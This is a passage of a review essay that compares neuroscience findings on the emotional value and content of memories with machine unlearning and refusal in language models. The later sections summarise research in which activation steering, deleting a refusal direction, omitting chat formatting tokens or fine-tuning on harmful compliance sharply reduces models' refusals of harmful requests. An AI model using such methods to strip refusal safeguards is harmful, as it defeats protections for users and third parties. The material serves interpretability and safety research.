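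Even Shpokayte and colleagues found that the two populations could have different effects on behaviour. Light on the cell bodies produced neither approach nor avoidance. Light on the fibres that run from these cells to the amygdala, or to the nucleus accumbens, a reward area, could produce both, and the fibres could change which behaviour they drove. *Emotional shaping of spatial encoding along the dorsal ventral axis*, a 2026 review, compares the two studies and treats the question as open. Biane and colleagues suggest that the findings could be reconciled if a cell's activity identifies the stimulus while the route its fibres take influences whether the animal approaches or retreats.

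### Adding a good memory to a bad one

Reconsolidation, the process by which a recalled memory becomes unstable and is stored again, might allow researchers to change the emotional value of an existing memory. Grella, Fortin and colleagues (2022), in *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear*, tried this by activating two memories at once. They marked dentate gyrus cells in male mice during a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experience, and gave the mice foot shocks in a chamber the next day. A day later, they returned the mice to the chamber for 20 minutes and activated the marked cells for half of that time.

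When the light was on during the first ten minutes, mice with a marked pleasant memory froze less during the next ten, after it went off. Days later, the researchers gave all the mice a brief shock elsewhere to revive the fear and put them back in the chamber. Those with a marked pleasant memory still froze less than control mice. In a separate experiment, the difference was present two weeks after the last training session. Switching on the pleasant memory in an unfamiliar place had no such effect, so the procedure seems to work only while the mouse is recalling the shocks.

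Grella and colleagues argue that the fearful memory took on some of the pleasant memory's emotional value, but their controls make this less certain. A neutral memory, of a visit to a clean cage, reduced later fear about as well as the pleasant one. They suspected that the new cage had been mildly exciting, so they repeated the test with mice that had stayed in their home cage. This neutral memory had no effect, while a pleasant memory, this time of receiving cocaine, again reduced fear when the mice returned to the chamber after the reminder shock. That result supports their view, but switching on a large number of randomly marked dentate gyrus cells, which hold no particular memory, also reduced fear. Disturbing the dentate gyrus during recall may be enough to weaken the fear, whatever the emotional value of the added activity.

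The experiment also used freezing to measure both the memory and its emotional value, so a mouse that had lost its fear of the chamber would look the same as one that had partly lost its memory of it. The result is evidence that a fear memory can change after recall, but much weaker evidence that its content stayed intact.

### Propranolol and the startle response

Researchers can measure what a person remembers separately from the emotion attached to it. In 2009 Merel Kindt and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam reported that a single dose of propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline-like signals, could remove the fear from a memory and leave the knowledge in place. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* (Bos, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) describes the method. On the first day, volunteers see two pictures, one of which usually comes with a shock. On the second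 day, they see that picture once more without a shock and take 40 milligrams of the drug around the time of this reminder. On the third day, the researchers play sudden loud noises and measure how strongly the volunteers blink, because fear of a picture normally makes the blink stronger. To measure knowledge, they also have the volunteers rate how much they expect a shock.

In the original study, the picture no longer strengthened the blink, but people still knew that it had been paired with a shock. The same laboratory found the effect in several more experiments. Bos and colleagues recount that it lasted and extended to related pictures and other settings. If these findings hold, they are the closest thing in humans to removing a memory's emotional value while keeping its content.

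Bos and colleagues then failed to find the effect in 44 people. The drug lowered the volunteers' blood pressure as expected, but the fearful blink was still there on the third day and persisted even through repeated pictures without a shock. After the first 24 people, the team changed the instructions to make the missing shock on day two more surprising, but this made no difference.

*Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* (Thome, Koppe and colleagues, 2016) describes an independent test in Germany with 80 women in four groups, one of which took propranolol and one a placebo. Two pictures were paired with shocks, and the reminder on the second day used only one of them. A selective effect should have made fear of that picture lower than in the placebo group. The propranolol group did respond differently to the two pictures, but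 only because the picture without a reminder startled them more than it startled the placebo group. The drug also did not stop the fear from returning after further shocks.

*In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt, 2017) tested in 40 people whether the drug would work less well if the reminder appeared against a new background. The drug did not work against either background, so the study could not answer the question.

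The usual explanation is that recall makes a memory unstable only under narrow conditions. The reminder has to contain a surprise, known as a prediction error, but too many surprises start new learning and leave the old memory unchanged. An earlier study from Kindt's laboratory supported this idea. Its volunteers learned that a shock followed every second showing of a picture. The reminders then showed the picture without shocks, so one showing contained no surprise, two contained one, and four contained several. Propranolol reduced fear only after the reminder with two showings.

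*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, repeated this experiment with 91 people and a plan registered in advance. The researchers found no sign that the drug had worked in the group with one surprise. However, the other two groups, in which the fear should have survived, did not clearly show it on the third day, so there was little to compare the treated memory with. The study therefore failed to find the effect, but it is weak evidence that there is none. The researchers had also replaced the pictures of a spider and a gun with abstract patterns, because volunteers in a pilot study had learned poorly with the originals.

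The effect may well occur only under narrow conditions, and animal studies give this explanation some support, but it is very hard to refute in humans. As Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe reconsolidation directly in people, so researchers infer it from a change in fear after the drug. When the fear does not change, they can always conclude that the memory never became unstable. Until someone can specify in advance a reminder that works in other laboratories, the original result is promising but has not proved dependable. Its repeated appearance counts somewhat in its favor, and the Amsterdam laboratory deserves some credit for publishing its own failures.

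### Region, cell and behaviour

The evidence for this separation is strongest at the level of brain regions, though it supports only a modest version of the claim. Damage to the amygdala and damage to the hippocampus affect emotional learning differently, and experiments on mice support this. But the two regions do not divide neatly into one for emotion and one for fact. Raybuck and Lattal (2011), in *Double Dissociation of Amygdala and Hippocampal Contributions*, temporarily switched off one structure or the other in mice before training. Some mice heard a sound that overlapped with a shock, and others heard a sound that ended some time before the shock.

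| What the mouse had to learn to fear | Amygdala off | Hippocampus off |
|---|---|---|
| A sound that overlaps with the shock | Impaired | Normal |
| A sound that ends before the shock | Normal | Impaired |
| The place where the shock occurs | Impaired | Impaired |

This is another double dissociation, but both sides involve fear. The mice learned to fear one of the sounds without a working amygdala. They needed both structures to fear a place, which is the kind of memory that Redondo et al. and Grella et al. studied.

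The hippocampus also carries information about value. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective*, a 2025 review, lists hippocampal signals in humans, monkeys, rats and mice that rise or fall with the reward an individual expects. These findings need not contradict Biane and colleagues, because a cell can track expected reward in one task without responding to good things in general. *Dynamic and stable hippocampal representations of social identity and reward expectation* (2023) is harder to reconcile with their results. Mice learned which other mice predicted a reward, and then the researchers reversed the rule. In dorsal CA1, at the upper end of the hippocampus, the cells that signalled reward stayed the same, while the cells that had identified individual mice changed completely. This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the vanilla milk. Both results may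 be correct, because the 2023 study concerned another part of the hippocampus and a social task, and its mouse-specific cells changed from one day to the next even without a reversal.

The firmest cell-level finding is that the same dentate gyrus cells can drive avoidance at one time and attraction at another. Individual amygdala cells seem more fixed in the value they signal, but the amygdala as a whole adapts quickly. *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala* (2018) followed cells in six mice while the researchers swapped the cues for reward and punishment. The mice changed their behaviour within 30 to 50 trials, and the amygdala's responses to the cues changed to match the new valences. Fixed cells and an adaptable amygdala are compatible if each cell keeps its value and the cues come to activate different cells. Colón and colleagues still list how the hippocampus codes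 context and valence among the main gaps in the field.

Knowledge and emotional response can be separated in behaviour, but how far depends on which measure counts as the emotional response. Bechara and colleagues used skin conductance. Bos and colleagues relied on the startle reflex instead, because they reasoned that skin conductance closely follows conscious expectation in their kind of experiment and so expected propranolol not to change it. In the three patients, however, skin conductance did not follow conscious knowledge. The two may usually go together in healthy people because both systems are working. A treatment could therefore reduce one sign of fear without changing another, and a person whose startle blink had returned to normal might still sweat, or still avoid the thing they had learned to fear.

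## Forgotten memories that animals can recover

A mouse that no longer freezes in the place where it received shocks may have lost the memory, or it may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. The psychologist Endel Tulving called the first failure a lack of availability and the second a lack of accessibility. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) applies this distinction to engrams, the traces that memories leave in brain cells. An engram is silent if natural cues fail to bring the memory back but artificially activating its cells succeeds. It is unavailable if both fail.

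A memory that returns without new teaching was stored all along, but a failed test doesn't prove that a memory is gone, because researchers may have used the wrong cue or stimulated the cells in the wrong way.

### Extinction and the return of fear

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the cue is repeated without its consequence. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone will gradually stop freezing if it keeps hearing the tone alone. The rat seems to have unlearned the link, and some physical evidence supports this. Josselyn and Tonegawa note that fear conditioning strengthens connections in the amygdala and that some extinction procedures reverse this strengthening.

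But extinguished fear often comes back. *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory* describes four ways in which this happens.

| Form of relapse | What happens after extinction |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes |
| Renewal | The animal meets the cue outside the place where extinction happened |
| Reinstatement | The animal receives the shock again without the cue |
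| Reacquisition | The animal receives the cue and the shock together again |

Spontaneous recovery is the hardest to explain as new learning, because the animal has had no further experience of the tone or the shock. Renewal is less clear if the test takes place in the room where the animal received the shocks, since it may fear the room rather than the tone. However, fear also returns in rooms the animal has never seen. After reinstatement, the animal may be more fearful in general, and after reacquisition it may have learned the link between tone and shock again.

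The usual explanation is that extinction creates a second memory, in which the tone is safe, and that this memory competes with the first. The second memory depends heavily on the place where the animal acquired it, so the fear tends to return elsewhere. Exposure therapy, which uses extinction to treat fear in people, does not remove fear memories permanently, according to *How Fear Memory is Updated* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Relapse shows only that some of the old memory survived, so extinction could both weaken the old memory and add a new one.

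### Separate cells for fear and extinction

In *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019) looked for the fear and extinction memories in the dentate gyrus of mice. They labelled the cells active either when the mice learned to fear a place or during extinction training. Extinction suppressed the cells active during fear learning and activated a second group. The researchers then used light to switch each group off or on.

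| Cells active during | Effect of switching them off | Effect of switching them on |
|---|---|---|
| Fear training | Less spontaneous recovery | More fear |
| Extinction training | More fear | Less fear, and no spontaneous recovery |

Josselyn and Tonegawa add that the mice showed no spontaneous recovery 6 days after extinction but did at 29 days. The original fear cells became active again at 29 days but not at 6, while the extinction cells showed the opposite pattern. Extinction had evidently suppressed the fear memory without erasing it.

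It is less certain that the extinction cells suppress the fear cells. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* suggests that the prefrontal cortex may inhibit the fear cells first, and that the extinction cells may form afterwards as the animal learns that the place has become safe. The fear memory survives in either case. *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear* reports that, in rats that had learned to fear a sound, reactivating hippocampal cells from the fear memory was enough to cause a relapse, while reactivating cells from the extinction memory inhibited relapse.

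Extinction may change the old memory as well as form a new one that competes with it, at least while the old memory's cells are active. Colón and colleagues list an experiment in which activating dentate gyrus engram cells during extinction strengthened the extinction and prevented renewal. If the two memories only competed, activating the old one should have made extinction harder.

### Silent engrams

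To form a lasting memory, brain cells have to make new proteins soon after the experience. Drugs that block this cause amnesia, and most neuroscientists took this to mean that the brain had failed to store the memory. Tomás Ryan, now at Trinity College Dublin, helped to test that assumption as a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as he recalls in Scientific American's *Forgotten Memories May Remain Intact in the Brain*. The experiment, published in 2015, went as follows:

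1. The researchers gave mice foot shocks in a chamber and labelled the dentate gyrus cells that were active at the time, so that these cells would respond to light.
2. Immediately afterwards, they injected some of the mice with anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, and the others with salt water.
3. A day later, they returned the mice to the chamber. The mice that had received the drug froze much less than the others.
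4. The next day, they put the mice in a different chamber and switched the light on and off. Both groups froze about equally while it was on.
5. A day after that, they put the mice back in the first chamber. The drugged mice still froze less than the others.

The light still made mice freeze eight days after training. It did not do so if the mice had received no shocks, or if the researchers had prevented learning by silencing CA1, two steps downstream of the dentate gyrus, during training. So the freezing was not just a reflex that any activity in the dentate gyrus would produce.

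Learning usually strengthens the connections that engram cells receive from other cells and gives them extra spines (small outgrowths where a neuron receives signals). The drug had removed both changes, but the cells were still more likely to connect to engram cells further along the circuit than to other cells there. The researchers proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory, and that stronger incoming connections help natural cues reach it.

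The amnesia was incomplete, however. Even in the drugged mice, the chamber reactivated engram cells slightly more often than chance. Some of what the light recovered may have been a weak memory that the drug had failed to block. The light also reversed amnesia when the researchers gave the drug after recall, so some treatments aimed at reconsolidation may hide a memory without removing it.

In later experiments, natural cues could trigger recall again. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe one experiment that restored the missing spines genetically, and another that strengthened the connections into the engram cells of mice bred to model early Alzheimer's disease. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* reports that stimulating engram cells with light let mice recognise another mouse two days later, without further treatment.

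### Everyday forgetting

*Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* tested whether mice that forget without drugs or disease also keep memories that they no longer show. Mice prefer to explore new objects, so a mouse that remembers one of two objects spends more time with the other. The mice preferred the new object a day after training, but after two weeks they explored both equally. The dentate gyrus was as active as before, but the test reactivated fewer of the original engram cells, and those cells had fewer spines.

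Shining light on the engram cells for three minutes just before the test restored the preference, as did giving the mice five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test. Mice that had never seen the objects learned too little in five minutes to show a preference an hour later, so the reminder must have relied on something left from the original training.

Repeated visits to the training box without the objects had the opposite effect, and mice stopped preferring the new object after only a week. These mice explored both objects more than usual, so they may have recognised the old object and been curious about its return rather than forgotten it. But switching off the engram cells during the empty visits preserved the preference, so the visits probably acted on the original memory.

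The researchers describe forgetting with the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of learning from surprise. It updates the strength $V$ of the link between a place and an object after each experience:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A strength of 1 falls to $(1-\alpha)^n$ after $n$ experiences without the object. After fourteen such experiences, it is 0.36 with a rate of 0.07 and 0.87 with a rate of 0.01, which the researchers used for mice in cages with extra toys. Those mice remembered the object after two weeks.

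The model fits the behaviour but cannot show whether forgotten memories survive, because its single number for each link could represent either the memory itself or how easily the animal can retrieve it. The researchers chose the second meaning and had to add an artificial boost to represent the reminder. The evidence that the memories survive comes from the experiments with the light and the reminder.

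Ryan describes similar results for interference, in which one experience makes it harder to remember another. Mice that saw objects in one place and then identical objects in a second place forgot which objects belonged in the first. Stimulating the original engram cells brought the memory back, and silencing them during the second experience prevented the forgetting.

### Memories from infancy

People remember almost nothing from their first years, and young rodents also forget quickly. Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, gave 17-day-old mice foot shocks in a chamber. The mice feared the chamber a day later. After eight days they no longer did, but mice trained as adults still feared it.

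At 63 days old, when the mice were adults, they froze when light stimulated the dentate gyrus cells labelled in infancy. Mice that had been in the chamber without shocks did not freeze, although the same number of their cells were labelled. Power and colleagues also stimulated CA1. Light flashing 4 times per second brought the fear back, but 20 times per second did not. If they had tried only the faster rate, they might have concluded that CA1 had lost the memory.

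They then tried to make the recovery permanent. They activated the cells for a chamber the mice had known in infancy while giving them shocks somewhere else. The mice later froze in the old chamber, but not in another one where they had received no shocks. This is good evidence that the brain had kept a representation of the old chamber. The fear was new, though, so the procedure did not restore normal recall of an old fear.

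*Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting* notes that strong reminders can also recover lost infant memories without artificial stimulation. Power and colleagues found that males did not lose these memories if their mother's immune system had been activated during pregnancy. These males still feared the chamber 15 days after training.

### The limits of artificial stimulation

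Josselyn and Tonegawa acknowledge that stimulating an engram shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does in normal recall. Light makes many cells fire together in a pattern that the brain would probably never produce. The light also affects neighbouring cells, and *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* concludes that activating the engram cannot fully explain the resulting improvements in memory.

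The label also gives researchers their own record of which cells were active during learning. Light can then activate those cells even if the brain has lost every way of doing so itself. A successful test therefore shows that the connections leading out of the cells survived, which may be only part of the memory.

Freezing is also a crude measure, since the light may activate a surviving route to the amygdala without the mouse recalling anything about the chamber. The object experiment is better in this respect, because the light was off during the test and the mouse had to tell two objects apart. But its control mice received no light, and Grella and colleagues found that activating randomly chosen dentate gyrus cells can change behaviour. A comparison with light on unrelated cells would have made the result more convincing. The five-minute reminder avoids both problems because it worked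 through the animals' senses.

### Savings

Psychologists had a way to detect hidden memories long before they could label cells. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and measured how long he needed to learn them again. He called the reduction savings:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{time to learn} - \text{time to relearn}}{\text{time to learn}}$$

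If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn at first and 660 seconds to relearn the next day, the savings are 34%. Ebbinghaus found savings of about 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month, so he had retained something of the lists even when he could not recite them.

People also get better at memorising with practice, so relearning time should be compared with the time taken to learn a new list on the same day. Even then, we cannot tell from savings whether a memory was partly lost or just hard to access. Someone who remembers half a list perfectly might save as much time as someone who faintly remembers all of it.

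Relearning counts as evidence of a surviving memory only if it is faster than first learning, an effect called savings. The same test applies to fear reacquired after extinction. Ryan says that mice bred to model Alzheimer's disease can relearn a task they have forgotten, but form a new engram when they do.

### Evidence of real erasure

Some memories do seem to disappear for good. Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009). They used a virus to raise levels of the protein CREB in a small share of cells in the lateral amygdala of mice, which made those cells more likely to become part of a fear memory. The virus also made the cells vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, which does not normally kill mouse cells. The researchers injected the toxin after the mice had learned to fear a tone.

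The mice then froze very little when they heard the tone. Josselyn (2010) reports in *Continuing the search for the engram* that the fear had not returned in tests 2, 5 and 12 days later. Killing a similar number of randomly chosen amygdala cells left the memory intact. Killing the CREB-rich cells before training did not prevent learning, and mice that had lost the memory could learn to fear the tone again. The loss was therefore specific to the memory the dead cells had stored.

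Showing that nothing else remained is harder. Josselyn accepts that the full memory may involve more amygdala cells or other parts of the brain. The mice might still have linked the tone with the shock but lost the cells that made them freeze in response. Twelve days is also fairly short. In Lacagnina and colleagues' mice, extinguished fear was still absent after 6 days but had returned by day 29. Retraining did not show whether any of the memory remained, because the researchers compared these mice with others that had never lost their fear. A savings test would have compared them with mice learning about the tone for the first time.

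Josselyn and Tonegawa describe another candidate for a destroyed memory. After training, researchers gave mice anisomycin and a substance that makes cells break down proteins. Anisomycin alone left a silent engram in the amygdala, but when researchers added the second substance, stimulating the inputs to the amygdala no longer brought the memory back. This suggests that the same memory can be hidden or destroyed, depending on what happens to the cells after learning.

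Whether a memory returns may also depend on how researchers silence the cells. In *Dentate gyrus is needed for memory retrieval*, Carretero-Guillén, Treviño and colleagues (2024) trained rabbits to blink at a signal, then blocked the output of the dentate gyrus for several days. The learned blink largely disappeared and returned once the block wore off. An earlier study had inhibited the cells themselves for several hours, and the memory did not return. Carretero-Guillén and colleagues suggest that a memory needs continuing activity in its circuit to survive, and that only the earlier method stopped this activity. This explanation remains tentative because they had only three rabbits in each group and the two methods differ in several ways.

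## Whether brain memory is a useful model for unlearning

Patients with amnesia can stay sad after forgetting the film that saddened them, and the same brain cells can drive a mouse away from a place and later attract it there. Such results suggest an argument about neural networks:

1. Brains keep the content of a memory separate from its valence.
2. Trained networks have a counterpart of each.
3. Therefore methods that change one and leave the other alone should carry over from brains to networks.

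The first premise is true only in a modest form, since mice need both the amygdala and the hippocampus to learn to fear a place. The second depends on what valence could mean in a network. Even if both were true, the conclusion would need more support, because two systems can divide their work in the same way and still need different tools. For example, a car and a sailing boat both separate steering from propulsion, but adjusting the fuel supply works only for the car.

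### What valence could be in a network

A useful definition of valence in a network should not depend on whether language models have feelings. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give such a definition in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They call a representation evaluative if it tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it tracks a property of the thing itself. For example, a model could represent ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive).

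The researchers repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks, let it choose one, and turned the choices into a score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations, which gave them a direction they call the preference vector. On 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless version, the probe's score was on average 4.52 points lower for the harmful one. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the score was 1.15 points higher for the harmful one. This reversal did not occur with a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes what a text is about. Adding the preference vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's could move the share of choices for a task from about 1% to about 99%.

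This is the closest counterpart to valence in recent work, and it resembles the experiment in which mice learned to avoid vanilla milk. In that experiment, a classifier could still recognise the milk from the mice's brain activity after they had come to dislike it, but the reversal in Gemma does not show that the model's description of each task stayed the same. Gemma's reversal also came from a prompt and left the weights unchanged, whereas the mice had learned something lasting.

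Other studies use similar words for different things. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Training the model to prefer a certain word raised the share of tests in which that word scored highest on this axis from 21% to 36.2%. But raising an option's score in the user's prompt did not make the model choose it more often, so the axis seems to measure the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how much it favours the word.

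In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and extracted a direction for each emotion. The main axis of variation ran from negative to positive emotions and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. The directions also influenced the model's stated preferences. Adding the "blissful" direction to an activity raised its rating by 212 Elo points, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

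Some of these effects may come from the emotional associations of individual words. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found directions for valence and for arousal (how calm or agitated an emotion is) in three models. Lowering arousal increased one model's refusal rate on a test of excessive refusal from 20% to 86%, and raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. They attribute this to typical words of refusal, such as "sorry", and agreement, such as "sure", lying in different parts of this emotional space, so that pushing the activations towards one part makes its words more likely. Steering a model along an emotional direction can therefore change its response without changing its evaluation of anything.

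It is also hard to steer a model along emotional directions without making its text less coherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters gave text steered towards joy 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, but text steered towards anger only 2.43.

The evaluation often depends on the content. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "terrified" direction was more active in the later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000. To react this way, the model has to know which doses are dangerous. Unlearning this fact would probably remove the reaction too, although the experiment did not test this. Content and valence would then be separate directions in the activations but not separately removable from the weights.

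### Harmfulness and refusal

A language model's refusals provide a more practical test of the second premise. If a model refused a request simply because it represented the request as harmful, changing either the representation or the refusal would change the other. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow the request and mark where the model should reply.

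Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it, while those at the end of the formatting tokens grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Leaving out the formatting tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the first position. They computed a refusal direction in the same way from refused and accepted requests at the second position. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction did so in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, so this test could not distinguish the two directions.

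To separate the two, the researchers instead asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that came to represent the request as more harmful should say "Certainly", while one that was only pushed towards refusing should say "No".

| Request | Change to the activations | Usual effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
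| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The refusal direction seems to partly affect word choice, since subtracting it on harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly".

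The researchers also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of those requests still indicated harm almost as strongly as before.

Several 2026 studies support some version of this separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the middle layers of a multilingual model represent harm similarly across languages. The change in activations that accompanies refusal is largest in later layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. In *HARC* (2026), the angle between the two directions varied with depth and, in Llama 3.1 8B, was largest in the late layers. Angles alone are fairly weak evidence, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular by chance. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because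 the two directions had opposite effects.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced the separation back through training. In OLMo-3 7B, directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining. Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. Deleting it lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero and barely affected the model's moral judgements. The pattern was less uniform in other models. Llama's refusals drew on moral content more broadly than OLMo's, which depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm.

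This separation exists in at least some models, but it does not quite match the one in the first premise. Harmfulness is already an evaluation, so these experiments separate a judgement from a response. The facts in a dangerous answer are separate from both, and changing either direction does not remove them. A model can represent a request for a nerve agent recipe as harmful, refuse it, and still have the recipe in its weights.

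### A changed response or lost content

Switching the valence of an engram changes what the animal does but keeps the memory. Refusal training is similar, because the model may keep the knowledge but refuse to use it. Unlearning instead aims to remove the knowledge. The closest human case is amnesia, although an amnesic person's response to something can outlast the memory that caused it.

The table shows what each pattern would look like in a language model. These descriptions are inferences from the definitions, and a real model could fall between two patterns.

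| Pattern | Direct question about the fact | Related judgements and tone | Relearning test with other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed response | Refusal | May change | The fact returns |
| Lost content, surviving response | No knowledge, or a guess | Still reflect the lost fact | The fact does not return |
| Retrained reference model | No knowledge, or a guess | Never reflected the fact | The fact does not return |

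Suppose a court has overturned a man's conviction for fraud, and he asks a company to remove the conviction from its model. After unlearning, prompts no longer elicit the conviction, and no relearning test recovers it. But the model still describes him as untrustworthy and recommends against lending him money. This could be worse for him than before, since nobody can now find out why the model describes him that way. The unlearning would still pass a benchmark that tests only for facts.

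A similar problem occurs when companies remove sensitive information from data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) mentions a recruiting model that had learned to favour men. Removing explicit mentions of gender did not fix this, because other details, such as attendance at a women's college, still revealed the applicant's gender.

A developer removing hazardous knowledge might want some of the model's responses to survive. For example, the model could lose the method for making a toxin but still recognise a request for it as dangerous. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could learn to refuse medical questions after losing most medical knowledge, which suggests that a model can refuse questions about a subject without knowing much about it. So a developer should decide separately what to do with the facts, the judgements and the refusals.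 Neuroscience is useful here because it makes the outcome in the second row of the table easy to imagine, although it does not provide a method for producing or preventing that outcome.

### Methods that borrow from the brain

Researchers have often cited biology when introducing unlearning methods. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller, 2024) surveys ideas from psychology, neuroscience and other fields that treat forgetting as useful. It describes natural forgetting as a change in how accessible engram cells are. A method that copied this faithfully would suppress knowledge without erasing it.

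Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Forget*, based their method, Forsaken, on a theory of active forgetting, in which certain cells release dopamine to break down a memory and adjust the amount in response to feedback. In Forsaken, a program called the mask gradient generator takes the place of these cells. It repeatedly changes the weights by an amount $\mu$, checks the model's outputs on the forget set, and adjusts the next change to reduce

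$$L = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{outputs on the forget set},\, P) + \lambda\,\omega\,\|\mu\|_1$$

Here $P$ is the typical output for data the model never saw. The second term penalises large changes, and $\omega$ increases the penalty for weights that matter to a small sample of retained data. Liu and colleagues took the distance measure from research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) and the penalty from ordinary neural network training. The loop of change and feedback resembles their account of dopamine, but almost any optimisation procedure has such a loop.

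They measured Forsaken's success with a membership inference attack. The forgetting rate is the percentage of examples identified as training data before unlearning that are no longer identified afterwards. If the attack identifies 80 examples before unlearning and 8 of them afterwards, the rate is 90%. Forsaken's rate averaged over 90%, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5%. This is a respectable result for hiding training data, but it does not support the biological claim that inspired the method, that active forgetting eliminates every trace of a memory.

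The borrowing is more literal in Hatua, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning using Forgetting Neural Networks*. Their networks multiply the weights of some layers by a factor that shrinks over time, based on Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve:

$$\varphi(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

A smaller $\tau$ means faster forgetting. According to their derivation, having one such factor per layer multiplies the network's whole output by the product of the squared factors. But shrinking every score by the same factor does not change which is highest. If a classifier gives "T-shirt" a score of 4 and "trousers" a score of 2, reducing both to a quarter lowers the probability of "T-shirt" from 88% to 62%, but the answer is still "T-shirt". Accuracy fell during the forgetting phases of the experiments, so the trained networks evidently did not follow this formula.

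A bigger problem is that the decay does not target the forget set. Hatua and colleagues alternated training and forgetting on two sets of small images, and used the forget set to decide when to stop. They aimed to stop when accuracy was 95% and an attacker could barely tell whether the forget images had been in the training data. A network that had only stopped overfitting would also meet both conditions. Ebbinghaus's curve describes how memories in general fade, so it is little help to a method that must remove some memories and keep the rest.

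Xu and Strohmer compare their method with ways in which people suppress memories. In the think/no-think task, for example, people see a reminder and try to keep the associated memory out of mind, which makes it harder to recall later. The researchers describe a process of blurring the unwanted memory and reinforcing the others, and give their loss one term for each:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{C}(Y; S) + \lambda\, I(S'; Z)$$

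When the aim is to remove training examples, $\mathcal{C}$ measures how badly the model's output $S$ performs on the task $Y$. The label $Z$ records whether data came from the retain set alone or from a mixture that includes the forget set. $I$ measures how much an auditor could learn about that label from $S'$, the part of the result being checked. If $I$ is zero, the auditor cannot tell the two sources apart.

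Xu and Strohmer's mathematics does not depend on the psychology, but the comparison is apt, perhaps more than they intended. The psychological studies they cite mostly concern memories that become harder to reach, and the guarantee they give can be checked from the model's outputs and the original data. Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure is a stricter test because it applies the same measure to the weights.

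### An engram written as an equation

Biology was most likely to contribute in *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which turned four criteria for an engram into conditions on a network's weights. Suppose the target is a classifier's knowledge of cats. The part of the weights that holds this knowledge, $W^+$, should have no effect when the input is any other image (specificity) and should reproduce the network's internal response to cats (reactivation). Adding $W^+$ to an untrained network should make that network recognize cats (sufficiency), and subtracting it from the trained network should remove that ability (necessity).

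Let the columns of $X^+$ be a layer's inputs for the target and those of $X^-$ its inputs for everything else. If the weights before training count as zero, the conditions lead to minimising

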